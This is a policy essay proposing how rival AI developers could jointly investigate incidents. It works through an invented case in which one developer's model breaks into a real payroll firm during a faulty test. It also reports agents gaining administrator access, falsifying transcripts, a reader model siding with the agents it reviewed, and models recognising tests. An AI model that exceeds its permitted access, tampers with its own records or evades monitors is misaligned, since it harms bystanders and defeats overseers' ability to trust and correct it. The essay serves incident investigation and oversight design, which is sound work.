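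The proposal that fits best comes from two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who point out in Common Dreams that no US agency has both the legal authority and the technical knowledge to investigate what happened at OpenAI. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems, and work with outside specialists such as METR. METR could then contribute its expertise without having to be invited. No such body appears to exist yet, and IAPP had thought it unlikely that any AI safety law would pass before the November election.

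Congress would also have to decide whether victims could use the new body's findings in court. At the September hearing Hawley summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". He could keep that view and still copy the air-accident rule, which keeps the board's report out of court, because the families of crash victims sue airlines and manufacturers successfully without it. Hugging Face could likewise claim damages from OpenAI using its own logs and whatever a court ordered OpenAI to produce, without the investigators' opinion about the cause.

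## How a joint AI investigation could run, step by step

Until Congress creates an investigating body, rival developers could agree on how to investigate their next shared failure. Nobody has run such an investigation, so the procedure below is based on the precedents. It takes its private warnings from vulnerability disclosure and CERT/CC, and its follow-up checks from the nuclear operators. Like air-accident inquiries, it separates fact-gathering from conclusions. The time limits are suggestions.

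### An invented case

In this invented case, a company called Proctor tests AI models for several developers. While updating a simulated company network, one of its engineers accidentally leaves a connection to the internet open for nine days. During that time, three rival developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, put their models through the test, which asks the models to break into a fictional payroll firm.

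In one run, Alder's model breaks into a real payroll firm, Kestrel, and damages its records. About 6,000 people get their wages three days late. Birch's model tries to enter Kestrel's systems in two runs and fails, so Birch has had a near miss. Cedar's model only uses the connection to look things up. Kestrel knows somebody attacked it, but not who.

On a Monday, Proctor's engineer finds the open connection and reports it to the host, the organisation that runs joint investigations. Proctor and the three developers signed a standing agreement with the host a year earlier, when none of them had anything to hide. The table counts days from the engineer's report.

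| Stage | Suggested time | Who decides | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Within 24 hours of the report | The host's duty officer | The inquiry opens anyway and records the objection |
| Preservation of records | Within 24 hours of the trigger | The duty officer sets the scope, and each company copies its own records | The host tells regulators, and the final report names the company |
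| Notice to victims | Within 24 hours of identifying them | The developer whose model was involved | The host tells the victims itself |
| Urgent warning to other developers | Within 48 hours of the trigger | The duty officer | The warning goes out without that company's help |
| Appointment of an investigator | Day 7 | The host's independent chair | The inquiry continues with the other companies' evidence |
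| Evidence gathering | Days 8 to 50 | The investigator | The final report lists what the company withheld |
| Replication on each model | Days 30 to 60 | The investigator | The investigator tests the public version of the model, if there is one |
| Factual review | Days 61 to 75 | The investigator on facts, a neutral reader on trade secrets | Publication goes ahead without the company's comments |
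| Publication | Day 90 at the latest | The investigator | The company can add a dissent but can't stop the report |
| Check on remedies | Six months after publication | The investigator | The host announces that the company hasn't shown that its remedy works |

### The first week

The duty officer opens an inquiry on Monday afternoon, before anyone has connected the fault to Kestrel. The officer can do this only because the trigger covers near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts as incidents. Including near misses would make the trigger too broad on its own, since almost any mistake in a test could do harm in some circumstances. The officer therefore also checks whether more than one developer holds evidence. If not, an ordinary third-party investigation is enough.

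Copying a threshold from existing law would be a mistake. California's threshold for mandatory reporting, for example, is too narrow. State officials said that the Hugging Face incident, the best-known of the year, did not meet it, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Each company then copies its records and sends the host a hash of every file. The records include transcripts, alerts, staff messages about the test, and the instructions and software that surrounded the model. They should also include an encrypted copy of the model, and the investigator needs a sealed environment to run it in.

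Speed matters most when copying records that a model could have accessed. OpenAI copied its agents' message board on 20 July, but it says agents had gained administrator access to the machines behind the board by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

Proctor's network logs show that models contacted Kestrel. On Tuesday Alder confirms that its model did the damage and calls Kestrel to explain what the model touched and which passwords to replace. If Alder and Birch couldn't tell whose model was responsible, the host would call Kestrel anyway and leave the question of blame for later. In July 2026 Anthropic notified the victims three days after finding the incidents, so 24 hours is demanding but realistic.

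By Wednesday the host has sent two warnings. In the first, it tells Proctor's other customers which test is faulty and which dates to search in their logs. In the second, it tells every other developer it can reach, whether or not they have signed the agreement, that models in a faulty test have attacked a real company. Neither warning names Alder. Each developer decides for itself whether to stop testing, because a collective halt could break competition law.

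The chair appoints an investigator from a list the companies approved when they signed. Each company may object once, and only by pointing to a conflict of interest. Alder, Birch, Cedar, Proctor and Kestrel all send technical experts, as companies do under the party system, but the investigator's own team writes the conclusions.

### From evidence to findings

Alder made 3,000 runs during the nine days, Birch 2,500 and Cedar 200. Alder's model broke into Kestrel in one of its runs, a rate of one in 3,000. Cedar points out that its own model attacked nobody, but by the 3/*n* rule, 200 clean runs show only that the model's true rate is probably below 1.5%, which is 45 times Alder's rate. The lack of attacks may mean that Cedar's model is safer, or only that Cedar tested it less.

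The investigator also finds that Alder's monitor raised an alert four days before Proctor noticed the fault. The engineer on call dismissed it because the test's instructions said everything was a simulation. The investigator interviews the engineer, who may bring a personal adviser but not Alder's lawyer. The investigator then asks the engineer's managers why nobody had told staff to check.

To compare the models fairly, the team builds a sealed copy of the test with an imitation of Kestrel's site. It runs each model 1,000 times, starting just after the model has found the site, because attacks are too rare to study in full runs. Alder's model attacks in 120 runs, Birch's in 110 and Cedar's in 10. The margin of error is about two percentage points for Alder and Birch, so the difference between them could easily be chance, and it was probably luck that Alder's model did the damage and not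 Birch's. Cedar's rate is 1%, with a margin of about 0.6 points, so its model really is less likely to attack.

These rates are useful for comparing the models but don't predict what would happen outside the laboratory, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises the copy as a test.

The team next compares how the three companies trained their models. Alder and Birch both used tasks that rewarded a model for reaching its target by any means, while Cedar had removed such tasks a few months earlier. This suggests the tasks may have contributed to the incident, but the companies' training differs in many other ways. Alder could check by retraining a small model without those tasks, the sort of ablation test METR has proposed.

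Even that may not identify the root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator who can't find a single root cause should be free to say so.

After 30 days, the investigator publishes a short statement of the established facts, like the preliminary report after an air crash. During the factual review, companies can correct errors and claim trade secrets, but they can't ask for softer wording. Any company that still disagrees may add a two-page response to the final report, an idea borrowed from CERT/CC.

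Six months later the team repeats its test on the current models. It also runs a new scenario that the developers haven't seen, because a developer can train a model to pass a known test.

#### When a company refuses

Most of the penalties in the table amount to bad publicity, which may not deter a company from withholding evidence it expects to look worse. The testing firm offers a better way to get that evidence. Proctor holds its own records of the runs, and its contracts could allow it to give those records to the investigator whenever the host opens an inquiry. Irregular has already called for a framework for sharing transcripts, and testing firms could include one in their standard terms.

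If the host ties the benefits of membership to reporting, as Gekker and colleagues suggest, it should still send urgent warnings to every member, because withholding one from Birch would mainly endanger companies like Kestrel. The host could instead deny Birch the detailed findings, such as the faulty training tasks, and keep a deposit Birch paid when it signed the agreement.

A company should be free to leave the investigation, but the investigator would keep the evidence the company had already supplied and tell the public that it had left. METR's terms for its report on four developers allowed companies to leave in secret.

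### Who sees what

Before they sign, developers will want to know who could see their evidence. The schedule below assumes that the investigator sees nearly everything relevant and that others see only what they can use. "Nobody" means that the information stays with the company that owns it.

| Evidence | Public | Rivals | Investigator only | Nobody | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Dates of the main events, discoveries and warnings | The same, but within days | Detailed logs | Unrelated activity | It shows who knew what and when, and reveals little about how to build a model |
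| Technical warning signs | A general description | Enough detail to search their own logs, within 48 hours | Raw alerts | Nothing relevant | Rivals may have the same fault. Details of unrepaired software flaws go only to the software's maker |
| Transcripts | Excerpts that the investigator chooses | The same excerpts | The full set | Customers' private data | A large collection could help a rival train its models |
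| Chains of thought | Short excerpts and paraphrases | The same | The full text for relevant runs | Text from unrelated runs | They help explain motive but can reveal training methods |
| Training data and rewards | A description of any defect | The faulty tasks, if their owner agrees | Relevant tasks, rewards and training records | Unrelated data | Rivals need to recognise the defect but not copy the rest |
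| Model size | Nothing, or a rough category | The same | Rounded figures, if they affect the findings | Exact figures | Size seldom explains an incident, but it reveals costs |
| Monitoring arrangements | The type of monitor, and whether and when it raised an alert | Results of testing it on other developers' transcripts | Settings and instructions | Parts that played no role | Full details could help attackers, or teach future models to avoid the monitor |
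| Staff decisions | What people in each role knew and decided | The same | Names, messages and interviews | Privileged legal advice | Management failures can be root causes, but naming junior staff would discourage candour |
| Release plans | Nothing | Nothing | Whether an affected model is in use or soon will be | Dates, prices and marketing plans | Rivals could use them to coordinate |
| Remedies | What each company changed, and the result of the later check | The same, after each has made its own decision | Evidence that the remedy works | Costs and rejected plans | The public needs to know whether the danger remains |

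In the invented case, the public would read that some of Alder's and Birch's training tasks rewarded reaching a target by any means. Cedar could receive examples of those tasks and check that it had removed all similar ones. It wouldn't learn how many of those tasks its rivals used or how they mixed them with other tasks.

Developers will probably object most to the row on staff decisions, because lawsuits often depend on who ignored a warning. Without that row, the report would describe a faulty network and a reckless model but omit that Alder could have stopped the attack four days earlier.

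### Records that need checking

A model that had access to its own records may have edited them, a possibility that air crash investigators don't face with an aircraft's flight recorder. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The true share is probably higher, because their automated search missed at least one case they already knew about. They saw only small, obvious experiments in tampering, but very skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

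The best protection against an unreliable transcript is a second record that the model couldn't reach. Alder's transcripts, Proctor's network logs and Kestrel's server logs all record the same attack. If both sets of logs show contact at a time when Alder's transcript shows none, the transcript is wrong or incomplete. Developers could also protect transcripts by storing them on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

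The amount of material is just as serious a problem. Suppose the average transcript in the invented case has two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript, and about 300 years of full-time work to read all 5,700. An investigation that has to finish in 90 days would have to use AI to read them.

AI readers make mistakes that are hard to notice. One of Wijk and colleagues' agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the important findings. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had that much time.

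Using two different models as readers gives some idea of how much they miss. Suppose one finds 40 genuine cases of misconduct, the other finds 35, and 28 are the same. If the readers work independently, the total is about

40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

The two models have found 47 cases between them, so by this estimate about three remain. The true number is probably larger, because similar models tend to miss the same subtle cases. People should also read a random sample of the passages that neither model flagged.

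A developer's own model is a poor choice for the main reader of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also couldn't rule out that reading about agents working together had encouraged it to side with those agents.

Asking Cedar's model to read Alder's transcripts would avoid this conflict but could send Alder's secrets to Cedar's computers. The investigator could instead run the readers on its own machines, using at least one openly available model. That would also avoid the delay Wijk and colleagues had when OpenAI's safety filters interfered with their analysis until the company removed the filters.

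### Possible hosts

The host needs to send warnings within two days, keep several companies' secrets, and publish findings even when its members dislike them. None of the obvious candidates can do all three yet.

| Host | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a company that refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Only what its members have agreed to | It would be judging its own members |
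| AI-ISAC | Planned | Probably none | The plans focus on industries that use AI |
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | Operating | It can publish the refusal | It needs developers' goodwill |
| Government board | Proposed in Congress | Subpoenas, if Congress grants them | It may take years to create and is open to political pressure |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Undecided | Its founders are likely to be investigated |

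The Frontier Model Forum could send the urgent warnings now, since six developers already share information through it. But none of the nine uses its agreement permits clearly covers publishing findings about a member. The Forum also hopes to share some information with governments, which would make it more useful for sending warnings but no more independent when judging its members.

An AI-ISAC could pass on the part of a warning that matters to banks or hospitals, but it would be a poor investigator for the same reason the forum would be.

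People have been asking for a government investigator for some time. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. MeriTalk reported that on 30 July 2026 a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face incident with independent auditors. The administration does not appear to have done so. In November members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

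The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, which brought together officials and experts from technology companies. The board couldn't issue subpoenas, but in 2024 it published a report that sharply criticized Microsoft's handling of an intrusion into its email service. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another intrusion. A new board would need subpoena power and members whom the government couldn't easily dismiss during an investigation.

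#### The developers' own standards body

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the companies had been working together for several weeks and compared the effort to airlines cooperating on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reports that the bill to protect such exchanges from antitrust claims had become part of the annual defence bill.

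The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. By late September the three companies planned to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body does not appear to have launched yet.

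Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA can fine or expel a broker because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a federal agency oversees it. Without similar laws for AI, a developer could ignore the new authority or resign from it.

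The authority could still help joint investigations, for instance by requiring members to keep the same kinds of records in the same format and to accept an outside investigator. It shouldn't choose that investigator, since its three founders would be among the companies most likely to need one.

The auditors' own independence could also become a problem. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of The Information's report, lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder, among the candidates for scientific adviser. The organisers had not approached everyone on the list, so she may not take the role. But if METR's head advised the body that certified auditors, METR would have a stake in the standards others used to judge its work.

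For now, the most practical choice is to have the forum send warnings and a nonprofit investigate under a contract that guarantees it access and the right to publish. If Congress creates a board with subpoena power, that board could take over the investigations, while the forum would continue to handle only warnings.

### Money and staff

An investigation would be cheap for the companies involved. Twelve people working for three months at $400,000 a year each would cost $1.2 million. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, and 40 working days at that rate would cost about $2.7 million more. Developers could pay into a common fund every year, in proportion to their size, so that none could cut off the money after reading an unfavourable draft.

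Finding the twelve people would be much harder, because most qualified people work for the developers. The host could keep a list of academics, nonprofit researchers and former employees, and borrow engineers from developers not involved in the incident. A yearly rehearsal on an old case would show which of them could do the work. In Gekker and colleagues' survey, experts ranked incident response plans third and information sharing sixth among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness.

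Government may not have enough specialists either. According to 李, some people working on the standards authority doubt the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

### Developers outside the group, and the victims

A small developer may have only three people working on safety and can't spare one for two months. It should receive the urgent warnings free, pay very little into the fund, and be allowed to have its testing firm supply most of the evidence. It should also have a vote on the host's rules, because otherwise the largest companies will write all of them.

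Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's machines and can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. But investigators can test such a model without asking permission. If Cedar had published its model's weights and refused to cooperate, the team could still have measured how often the model attacked, but it would have learned nothing about Cedar's training.

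Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so investigators could include those models in the replication from the start. Getting transcripts from these developers would be harder, because American companies already accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models, and both governments might object to sharing transcripts. A parallel investigation is more realistic: the Chinese developer could run the same scenario in China, or let a laboratory in a third country run it, and the two teams could publish their results on the same day. Urgent warnings should still go to Chinese developers, since a model can attack a company in any country.

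Victims have a strong claim to take part. Kestrel holds records that Alder's model couldn't alter, and Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI confirm that its agents were responsible. Kestrel should be able to send a technical expert, read the draft account of what happened to it, and add its own statement to the report. It doesn't need to see Alder's training data. It should keep its right to sue, but the lawyers handling any lawsuit should stay out of the investigation.

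### Three objections

Allowing 90 days for the report lowers the risk of publishing a wrong explanation. Anthropic needed about two months to discover that its first explanation was wrong, and air-accident investigators usually take a year or more to publish their final reports. Alder may have replaced the model before the report comes out, but the causes of misconduct often outlast a model because developers reuse training tasks. The warning still goes out within 48 hours. If an attack is still under way, the companies' own response teams should stop it without waiting for the investigator.

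The procedure could also strengthen the largest developers. People in the industry already fear that the standards authority might create barriers for competitors, especially open-weight developers. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in its first round of assessments, so they could later have to meet standards written by their rivals. A joint investigation carries less of this risk because it doesn't decide who may sell a model. That would change if large customers began to buy only from members, and small companies would then need a cheap way to join.

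The most serious objection is that a voluntary procedure would make weak self-regulation look respectable. Alder could sign the agreement, praise it to legislators, and withdraw the first time it faced an embarrassing finding. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

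The White House accord of September 2026 gives some reason for doubt. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as keeping the United States on a path of self-regulation. In December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledge is still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

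The agreement should therefore give its members no exemption from reporting laws, lawsuits or subpoenas. GovAI would go further and legally require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and checks that developers carry out their remedies. That would be better than a voluntary procedure, but the developers don't have to wait for it. A voluntary investigation would at least show legislators which evidence companies hand over willingly. If Alder withdrew on day 40 and lost nothing, Congress would know that the investigator needed subpoena power.
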